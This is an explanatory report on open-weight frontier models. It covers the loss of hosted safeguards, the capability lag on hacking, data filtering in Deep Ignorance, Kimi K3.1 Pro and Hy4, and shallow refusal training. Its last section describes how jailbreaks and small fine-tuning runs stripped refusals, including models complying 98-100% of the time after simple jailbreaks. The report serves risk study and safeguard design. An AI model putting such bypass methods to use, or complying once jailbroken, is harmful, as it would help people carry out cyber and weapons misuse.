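# Open-weight frontier models: safeguards, staged release through the cloud, and resistance to fine-tuning

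## What publishing a model's weights gives away

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, instead run on machines their developers control, and customers reach them over the internet. Meta helped popularise open weights for language models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with R1 in early 2025, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most of the capable open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, among them Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. American companies publish weights too, though OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models for their own services.

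Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) put some protections in place against misuse. Many of these protections depend on the developer holding the only copy of the weights, which is no longer the case once the weights are published.

### Weights, hosting and downloads

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then contain most of what the model has learned. A comparatively small program uses the weights to turn a user's text into an answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone who has the weights, the program and a powerful enough computer can run the complete model.

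"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", because an open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was made. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the standard open-source definition requires. People who download a model can therefore usually alter it without being able to find out what it was trained on.

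With hosted access, every prompt passes through the provider's computers. The provider can log it, screen it before the model answers, screen the answer before the customer sees it, and close the account of a customer who keeps asking for malware. The provider can also correct a fault by changing the one copy that everybody uses. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop offering that model, but it cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

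When someone runs downloaded weights privately, the developer does not see the prompts or outputs and has no account to close. It can publish a corrected version of the model, but people with bad intentions will keep using the original.

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a third-party host, which is a company other than the developer (often a cloud provider) that runs the model for its own customers. The host sees the prompts and can filter them or ban people. The developer can do none of this, and if one host turns a customer away, the customer can look for a less strict host or rent a machine to run the model on.

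### Two layers of safeguards

Model-level safeguards are protections contained in the weights. Refusal training produces one kind by teaching a model to decline harmful requests. Data filtering produces another by leaving selected dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model doesn't learn it. Service-level safeguards are protections that whoever hosts the model runs outside the weights.

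| Safeguard | Layer | Does it travel with the files? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model | Yes, but the holder can train them away |
| Missing knowledge | Model | Yes, but the holder can try to teach it back |
| Input and output filters | Service | No; a developer can publish a filter too, but the holder decides whether to run it |
| Monitoring of use | Service | No |
| Identity checks and bans | Service | No |
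| Fixes and withdrawal | Service | No; a fix reaches only those who download again |

Filters are worth publishing alongside the weights, since an honest business may well want them. Casper and colleagues call such tools very valuable, but also trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Developers of closed models tend to combine training, filters and enforcement of their usage policies, so that one can catch what another misses. Only the training is certain to be present in a private copy of an open-weight model.

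### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and tampering

Suppose a bookseller trains a model never to reveal who the murderer is in a detective novel.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the weights. For example, if a bookseller's model is trained not to reveal endings, a customer might get it to name the murderer by claiming to be proofreading the last chapter. The model would still refuse the next customer, who would need a trick of their own. If the bookseller hosts the model, its staff can find the trick in the logs and block it.

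Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Most fine-tuning is done for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as teaching a model to draft in a law firm's style. But someone could also fine-tune the bookseller's model on questions about novels paired with frank answers, and the resulting copy would tell anyone who asked who the murderer was, without having to be tricked. Even fine-tuning for innocent purposes can weaken a model's refusals.

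Tampering covers any change to a model's weights or inner workings that weakens its safeguards, including fine-tuning. Someone with technical skill could find the part of the bookseller's model that produces the refusal and edit those weights directly. Hosted models can also be tampered with if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, but the provider can inspect the data and the result. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, tamper resistance is a matter of degree, best measured by how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo the safeguards.

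### What it takes to run and alter a frontier model

Hardware is the main practical obstacle. Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. At 16 bits each, a common precision, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of about four bits each, and the published files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing for AI.

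To serve the model at a useful speed, a machine has to keep nearly all of this in fast memory. Most of K3 is made up of 896 blocks of weights called "experts". It uses 16 of them for any given token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts. Eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) with 192 gigabytes each have about 1.5 terabytes in total, which Yotta Labs considers realistically too little. The model card lists a Dell server with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, eight of which hold about 2.3 terabytes.

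No one will run K3 on an ordinary laptop, but running it is easier than these figures suggest. Anyone can compress published weights by storing each with fewer bits, which usually reduces quality, and share the smaller copy. Developers can also rent the machines. In a post also titled *Kimi K3*, the GPU-rental company Vast.ai markets its service to those who want to run the model. Yotta Labs advises most teams against running K3 themselves, because a cluster pays off only at sustained high volume. That is sound advice for a business, but someone with a single harmful project may need the machines for only a few days. Many weaker open-weight models also need far less hardware.

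Altering a model can take more hardware than running it. Retraining all the weights takes several times the memory, because the training program stores extra numbers for each weight. Common methods avoid most of this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. More important, only one person has to alter the model and share it, and everyone else need only download and run the result. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards and then shared.

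### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on what the published models can do. The usual measure is their lag behind closed models, meaning the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on some set of tests and an open-weight model matching it.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader on December 3, 2026, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag has not narrowed steadily in Raschka's figures. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at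 its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. These figures count only models that the public could use. Closed developers may have had equally good models in-house for some time before release, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

Dangerous skills are a more telling comparison for security, and the most detailed public work on them concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

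The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were probably the best open-weight models at hacking when they were released, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest were tasks a data analyst might manage, and the hardest were for experts with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

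AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

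AISI cautions that its tests probably understate slightly what the open-weight models can do, because its staff made no special effort at elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. A determined attacker would make that effort, so the real lag may be somewhat shorter. AISI also notes that the ranges had no active defenders and are few, which makes them weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how large the lag is in other fields, such as biology.

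Price further favours the open-weight models. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could buy more than forty attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

A short lag can still mean a wide difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of whether a model can build a complete working attack from a given vulnerability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top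 US models.

That difference did not protect anyone for long. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor, whose weights had been public since November, performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new and better-defended ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the level of skill available to everyone had risen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, which matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index. If the recent pattern holds, a closed developer that restricts a new hacking capability can expect to give defenders about half a year before something comparable is free to download.

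### What people value in openness, and what they fear

People value open weights mostly for the control they give. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. A company can adapt the model to its own tasks and, because released weights can't be recalled, build on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to work on a phone with no signal. Some safety research also requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent work on a near-frontier model possible. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko quotes Kyle Chan of the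 Brookings Institution, who says that once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own machines, and its maker gains influence it could not have gained with its own hardware.

The fear is that a dangerous capability, once published, stays available to everyone for good. AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Hacking is the most pressing case at present. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks autonomously and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has an interest in how open-weight models compare, but they also acknowledge that the same capabilities help defenders. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global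 AI Safety*, accepts that users can often remove the guardrails and that no developer has a "kill switch" for a downloaded model, but still opposes an American ban. Hedlin argues that under a ban Chinese models would keep spreading and the United States would lose its best chance to make open-weight models safer.

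## Leaving dangerous capability out during training

Service-level safeguards don't apply to a downloaded model, so a developer that plans to publish weights has good reason to limit what the model learns. The main way to do this is data filtering, which worked well in a careful 2025 experiment that kept small models from learning facts related to biological weapons. In autumn 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Tencent used filtering to try to limit hacking ability in models more than a hundred times larger. Moonshot's figures show a much smaller effect than the 2025 experiment found.

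### How data filtering works

A developer starts by choosing a domain and describing it precisely enough for software to recognise. "Dangerous biology" is too vague, because papers on vaccine design and papers on making a virus more infectious share much of their vocabulary. Developers can instead collect documents that experts consider relevant, along with test questions on the same subject, and use these as a proxy for the danger.

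Next, the developer sorts the training data, which contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, far too many for people to read. A keyword search can clear most of them with very little computation. A small AI model trained on labelled examples can then classify the rest by context, separating a weapons text that mentions "pathogen" from a leaflet about washing hands that uses the same word.

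The developer drops the documents that fail the filter, or replaces them with harmless texts from the same field. A strict filter also removes a lot of ordinary science, and the replacements can make up some of that loss.

The model then trains on the data that passed the filter. Training usually has three stages, and the model can learn dangerous skills in any of them. In pretraining, it learns from a very large amount of general text. Mid-training, also called annealing, uses a smaller, higher-quality selection. Post-training turns the model into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. Filtering from the start of pretraining is the most thorough option, but a developer who later finds that the filter missed dangerous material may have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage.

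Finally, the developer checks that filtering the data made the model worse at the dangerous subject but not at anything else. The best comparison is with a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data. Training this second model is expensive, which helps explain why few developers publish such comparisons for large models.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

The bookseller's model refuses to name the murderer, but its weights still contain the name. A little fine-tuning can bring the name out, because it only has to remove the refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, so the same description would apply to refusals.

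Suppose the bookseller tears out the last chapter before training instead. The weights then contain no ending to uncover. Anyone who wants the model to know who did it has to find the chapter and teach it, and learning a body of new facts takes much more training than dropping a habit. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer had consistently been enough to undo earlier attempts at tamper resistance. (A step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.)

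Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has two weaknesses. A capable enough model may work out the missing information from the rest of its training data. And if someone pastes the missing material into the prompt, the model can use it.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering biology from the start

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The models differed mainly in the filter.

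The researchers focused on what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts about biology and laboratory technique that are harmless in themselves but accompany dangerous expertise. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts.

To build the filter, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the training data, passed without further review. To review the rest, the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents.

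The study compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak version filtered the pretraining data the same way but ran the classifier on the annealing documents the word list caught. The classifier labeled nearly half of these harmless, so the weak version dropped only 4.96% of the annealing documents. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training.

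The researchers first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model has to judge each answer separately, without seeing the others.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking (a defence added after pretraining) lowered scores further. The general tests covered subjects such as law and history, everyday physical reasoning, and reading comprehension. They also covered school and college biology, the knowledge an imprecise filter would be most likely to damage. O'Brien and colleagues report at most minor effects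 on general ability and no overall loss outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

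This is strong evidence that leaving knowledge out of training withstands attack for longer than other model-level safeguards, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. A determined group could train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much training it would take to overcome the filtering. Even the unfiltered model had also learned little dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained the models only until the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the original test, barely more than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer.

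The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, reasoning that a misinformed model might resist correction even better than one that lacked the knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-related text, even when false, helped the models guess.

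The clearest limit of filtering is that models can still use the missing facts when the prompt supplies them. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

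O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is a fair answer for a small model that only repeats what an abstract contains, but it is less reassuring for a frontier model, which can find and read hundreds of papers and apply them to a practical problem.

Other work supports the basic result. Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open-weight Inkling models, cites Chen and colleagues (2025) alongside *Deep Ignorance* in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It cites both for the finding that removing documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics lowers scores on tests of harmful capability and leaves unrelated abilities intact. By 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how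 much they removed or how they checked the result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a small cut in a large gain

Moonshot was more forthcoming when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its Kimi blog describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which discusses the announcement's section on hacking, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with those security tasks.

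For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both training stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this model with a version trained on that material, using an in-house test of building exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) for real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the software's usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for two other models.

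| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (the released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Moonshot's released model, K3.1 Pro, gained 47.7 percentage points on its predecessor, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without filtering. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the gain. It looks more effective when measured by failures, since the filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one. Filtering also left K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, while the unfiltered version would have been slightly above it.

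Even the 9.5 points are uncertain. Moonshot hasn't published the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. All four scores are what a test of 21 tasks would produce, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If that is the size of the test, the whole measured effect of the filter is two tasks, which could easily be luck. (A test of 42 or 63 tasks would fit the scores too.)

The comparison also doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost points, because Moonshot's figures are only for the model as released. This matters less than it would if the model had lost more points, since an attacker can already use the released model to solve four in five tasks without any fine-tuning.

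AISI has tested K3.1 Pro since the weights came out. In December, it found that the filtered model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges. AISI had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so its tests can't isolate the filter's effect. They do show that, even with the filter, K3.1 Pro was not noticeably further behind the closed frontier than earlier open-weight models had been.

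AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. A small cut in capability can be enough to avoid extending the frontier, but making a model safe in the hands of attackers would require a much larger one.

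### Hy4: a broader cut, with less to judge it by

Tencent launched Hy4, a model with 770 billion parameters, on November 4, 2026. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (analyzing a program without its source code to learn how it works) and penetration testing (finding a system's weak points by attacking it with the owner's permission). Tencent says in its press release that it trained Hy4 on defensive security data instead.

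InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Reuters, reports that Tencent's own security staff also tested Hy4. They found no sign of a raised risk that people would use it to break into software, and they found that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Without scores, which the article doesn't give, or an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, a reader can't tell whether the filter made Hy4 worse at hacking or whether the model would have been unremarkable at it anyway.

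At the launch, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and a system card, which documents the model's safety testing, "in the coming days". It released both on November 20. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the licence allows commercial use and modification, and that Tencent supplied resources for fine-tuning. *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the card covers Tencent's evaluation methods, test results and known risks.

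Tencent also published the pretrained base model, which is the model before post-training turned it into an assistant. Developers usually add refusals during post-training, so a base model may have few or no refusals to remove. Tencent's filtering of the pretraining data is then the main protection in the weights. Outsiders can now fine-tune the base model on security material and measure how quickly it learns, which would test the filter better than any claim Tencent could make about it.

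### Does filtering suit biology better than hacking?

Thinking Machines gives a reason to expect filtering to work better in some fields than in others. A meaningful share of biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagent works, under what conditions and with what result. Nobody can deduce these from general principles. A model learns them from particular documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data.

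Hacking depends much more on general skill. To write an exploit, a programmer has to understand how software uses memory, follow data through unfamiliar code and find out why an attempt failed. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, so a model that learns to repair software learns much of what it needs to attack it. A model can also run an attack, see that it failed and try something else within seconds, while an experiment with a virus takes a laboratory and a lot of time. A model can therefore make up for missing facts by trial and error far more easily in hacking.

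The results so far fit this account, but the two main experiments differ in almost everything else too.

| | *Deep Ignorance* models | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Biology | Hacking |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | About 2.8 trillion |
| Stages filtered | Pretraining and annealing | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| What the test measured | Knowledge of facts | Building working exploits |
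| Effect of filtering | Down to chance on the harder test | From 90.5% to 81.0% |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Withstood up to 10,000 steps | Not part of the comparison |

The training stage at which data is filtered may matter as much as the domain. K3.1 Pro was built from K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. Moonshot removed material only from later stages, so K3.1 Pro probably kept what K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Removing exploit material from pretraining as well might have lowered the score by much more than 9.5 points.

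The tests also favour biology, because multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is what a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio does not measure the ability to cause harm, which may also require a model to interpret images and use tools. If they had tested whether a model could help someone through a failed experiment, general reasoning would have counted for more, and filtering might have looked less effective.

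Thinking Machines calls this an open research question. It concedes that a capable model may work out what a developer filtered out, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. The first concern grows as models improve, so results from a model with 6.9 billion parameters are weak evidence of what a frontier model could reconstruct from the biology left in its training data.

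A fair test would be to train one large model from scratch without either subject and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, then give both factual questions and practical tasks in each field. Until someone does this, the contrast between biology and hacking is a plausible hypothesis with some evidence, but it is still a reasonable guide for a developer deciding where to spend effort. Filtering out biology takes few resources and, at least at small scale, leaves the model with a lasting gap in its knowledge. A developer that filters out hacking material should expect a reduction in skill, and should measure that reduction before relying on it.

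### The cost to defenders

Defenders also use much of what Tencent removed. Analysts reverse-engineer malware to find out what it does, and companies pay penetration testers to break in before criminals do. A free model that is poor at both is less useful to a hospital or a small software firm, which may have no other expert help. Attackers can switch to a model whose developer filtered nothing, so on this view filtering mostly takes capability away from people who follow the rules.

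Moonshot replies that an open-weight model remains useful for defence after dangerous capability is left out. According to AsiaOne, the company argues that such models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Maier reports that Moonshot also wants capability to spread gradually. The claim about defence is probably true of K3.1 Pro, but only because little capability was left out. A model that solves 81% of exploit tasks can greatly help defenders, and attackers just as much.

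According to InternetUA, Tencent trained Hy4 to find vulnerabilities and help fix them, but not to break into systems. This would keep the security skills that most software teams need. It only partly separates defence from attack, because finding a vulnerability is also the first part of an attack, and defenders sometimes need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix urgently.

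In biology, the drawbacks for honest users seem easier to accept, because a filtered model can still use what its user gives it. A virologist, for example, can put the relevant papers in the prompt and get help with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could open a database of sensitive papers to trusted customers only. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, because anyone who obtains the papers can give them to a downloaded copy.

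## Whether trained refusals survive jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Even after filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved four in five of Moonshot's exploit tasks. When a dangerous ability remains in the weights like this, the main safeguard released with them is the model's refusal training. This training works well against plain requests but poorly against people willing to spend an hour getting around it.

### How a model learns to refuse

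A pretrained model continues text. If someone types a question about breaking into a house, it may continue with an answer, more questions or a page of a crime novel. Developers mainly use two methods to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In preference training, the model writes its own replies and gets a reward for those that human or automated judges prefer. If the judges prefer replies that refuse harmful requests, the model learns to refuse them.

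Both methods adjust how likely the model is to pick each next token. Neither includes a step that finds and deletes dangerous knowledge, and the training can succeed while changing very little. Suppose the bookseller's staff write a thousand replies that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal the ending." The model can match them by learning to start with an apology, because text that starts that way rarely goes on to name the murderer.

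In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight assistants. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then tested the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, and had them continue from the first words of a refusal. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Since the pretrained models could already continue a refusal, safety training had to teach them little more than how to start one.

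To check that real safety training had taken the shortcut, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each assistant with its pretrained version, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. If the assistant gives token *w* the probability *p(w)* at a given position and the pretrained model gives it *q(w)*, the divergence at that position is the sum over all tokens of *p(w)* × log(*p(w)*/*q(w)*). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so an assistant already well into a harmful answer would continue much as if it had never had safety training. When a reply already had a cooperative opening, the assistants' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half as that opening got longer.

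Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that people don't naturally write training examples in which the assistant gives half of a dangerous answer and then refuses to continue. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no penalty for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens, however many updates the developer makes.

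Training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues did this by training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several common jailbreaks less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard one, with much of the gain well past the opening words. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similarly sustained effect in models that reason before they answer. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow safety training as normal in current models. Deeper refusals also still depend on the model's weights, which anyone with a copy can retrain.

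### Jailbreaking DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The clearest recent test of refusals in a strong open-weight model comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get harmful help from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which CAISI (2026) placed about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. Their requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. They first asked plainly, then tried three jailbreaks that required no machine-learning expertise. They used DeepSeek's own hosted service and did not alter the weights.

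The model refused every plain request. With any of the three jailbreaks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbreaks took an attacker roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was also the most successful, at 100%. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and the testers reused it unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

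The first of these results is a warning for anyone judging a release. A developer could truthfully report that V4-Pro refused 100% of harmful requests, but readers would learn almost nothing from that figure about how well the refusals hold up when someone tries to get around them.

Struppek and colleagues don't say how many requests they made or how they decided that an attack had succeeded. A detailed answer about a weapon can be wrong, and the ordinary biology and coding tests they used to check the model's ability can't show whether its harmful answers would work.

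DeepSeek can respond to these findings on its own service, for example by filtering out the text of a known jailbreak, but it can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak can keep working on a private copy because the weights and the prompt can both stay the same. A new version doesn't necessarily fix the problem either, as the jailbreak from V3.2 shows.

Hosted models can be vulnerable to jailbreaks too. In July, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four closed models. It defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough to find one for hacking alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini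 3.1 Pro took less than $300. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which include filters and monitors as well as refusals. The comparison doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from refusals, the part of the defences that would remain if the model's weights were published.

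### What a high refusal rate is worth

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose a model resists 95% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The attacker has better than even odds after 14 attempts.

| Attempts the model resists | Gives way at least once in 20 tries | Gives way at least once in 100 tries |
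|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent. The formula can overestimate the danger, because a trick that fails once will probably fail again on the same request, and a model may keep refusing on some subjects however often people ask. It can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn from failed attempts and share jailbreaks that work. Once the jailbreak for V3.2 was public, a person could succeed on the first attempt by using what others had found through trial and error.

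A host may close a user's account before the twentieth jailbreak attempt, but failed attempts on a private copy of the model use only a little computing time.

### From ten harmful examples to harmless data

An attacker who can fine-tune a model doesn't need to find a jailbreak. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful instruction after being trained on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, at a cost of less than $0.20. The open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat also lost most of its refusals after training on a small set of such examples.

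Another set of ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful and still made both models generally compliant. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore can't rely on screening its customers' data for dangerous content. Popular datasets that researchers compiled only to make models more useful also weakened refusals, but less.

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues described shallow refusals, which help to explain these results. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Six weight updates raised the share of test requests that drew a harmful answer from 1.5% to 87.9%. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 updates, although that experiment measured knowledge rather than refusals.

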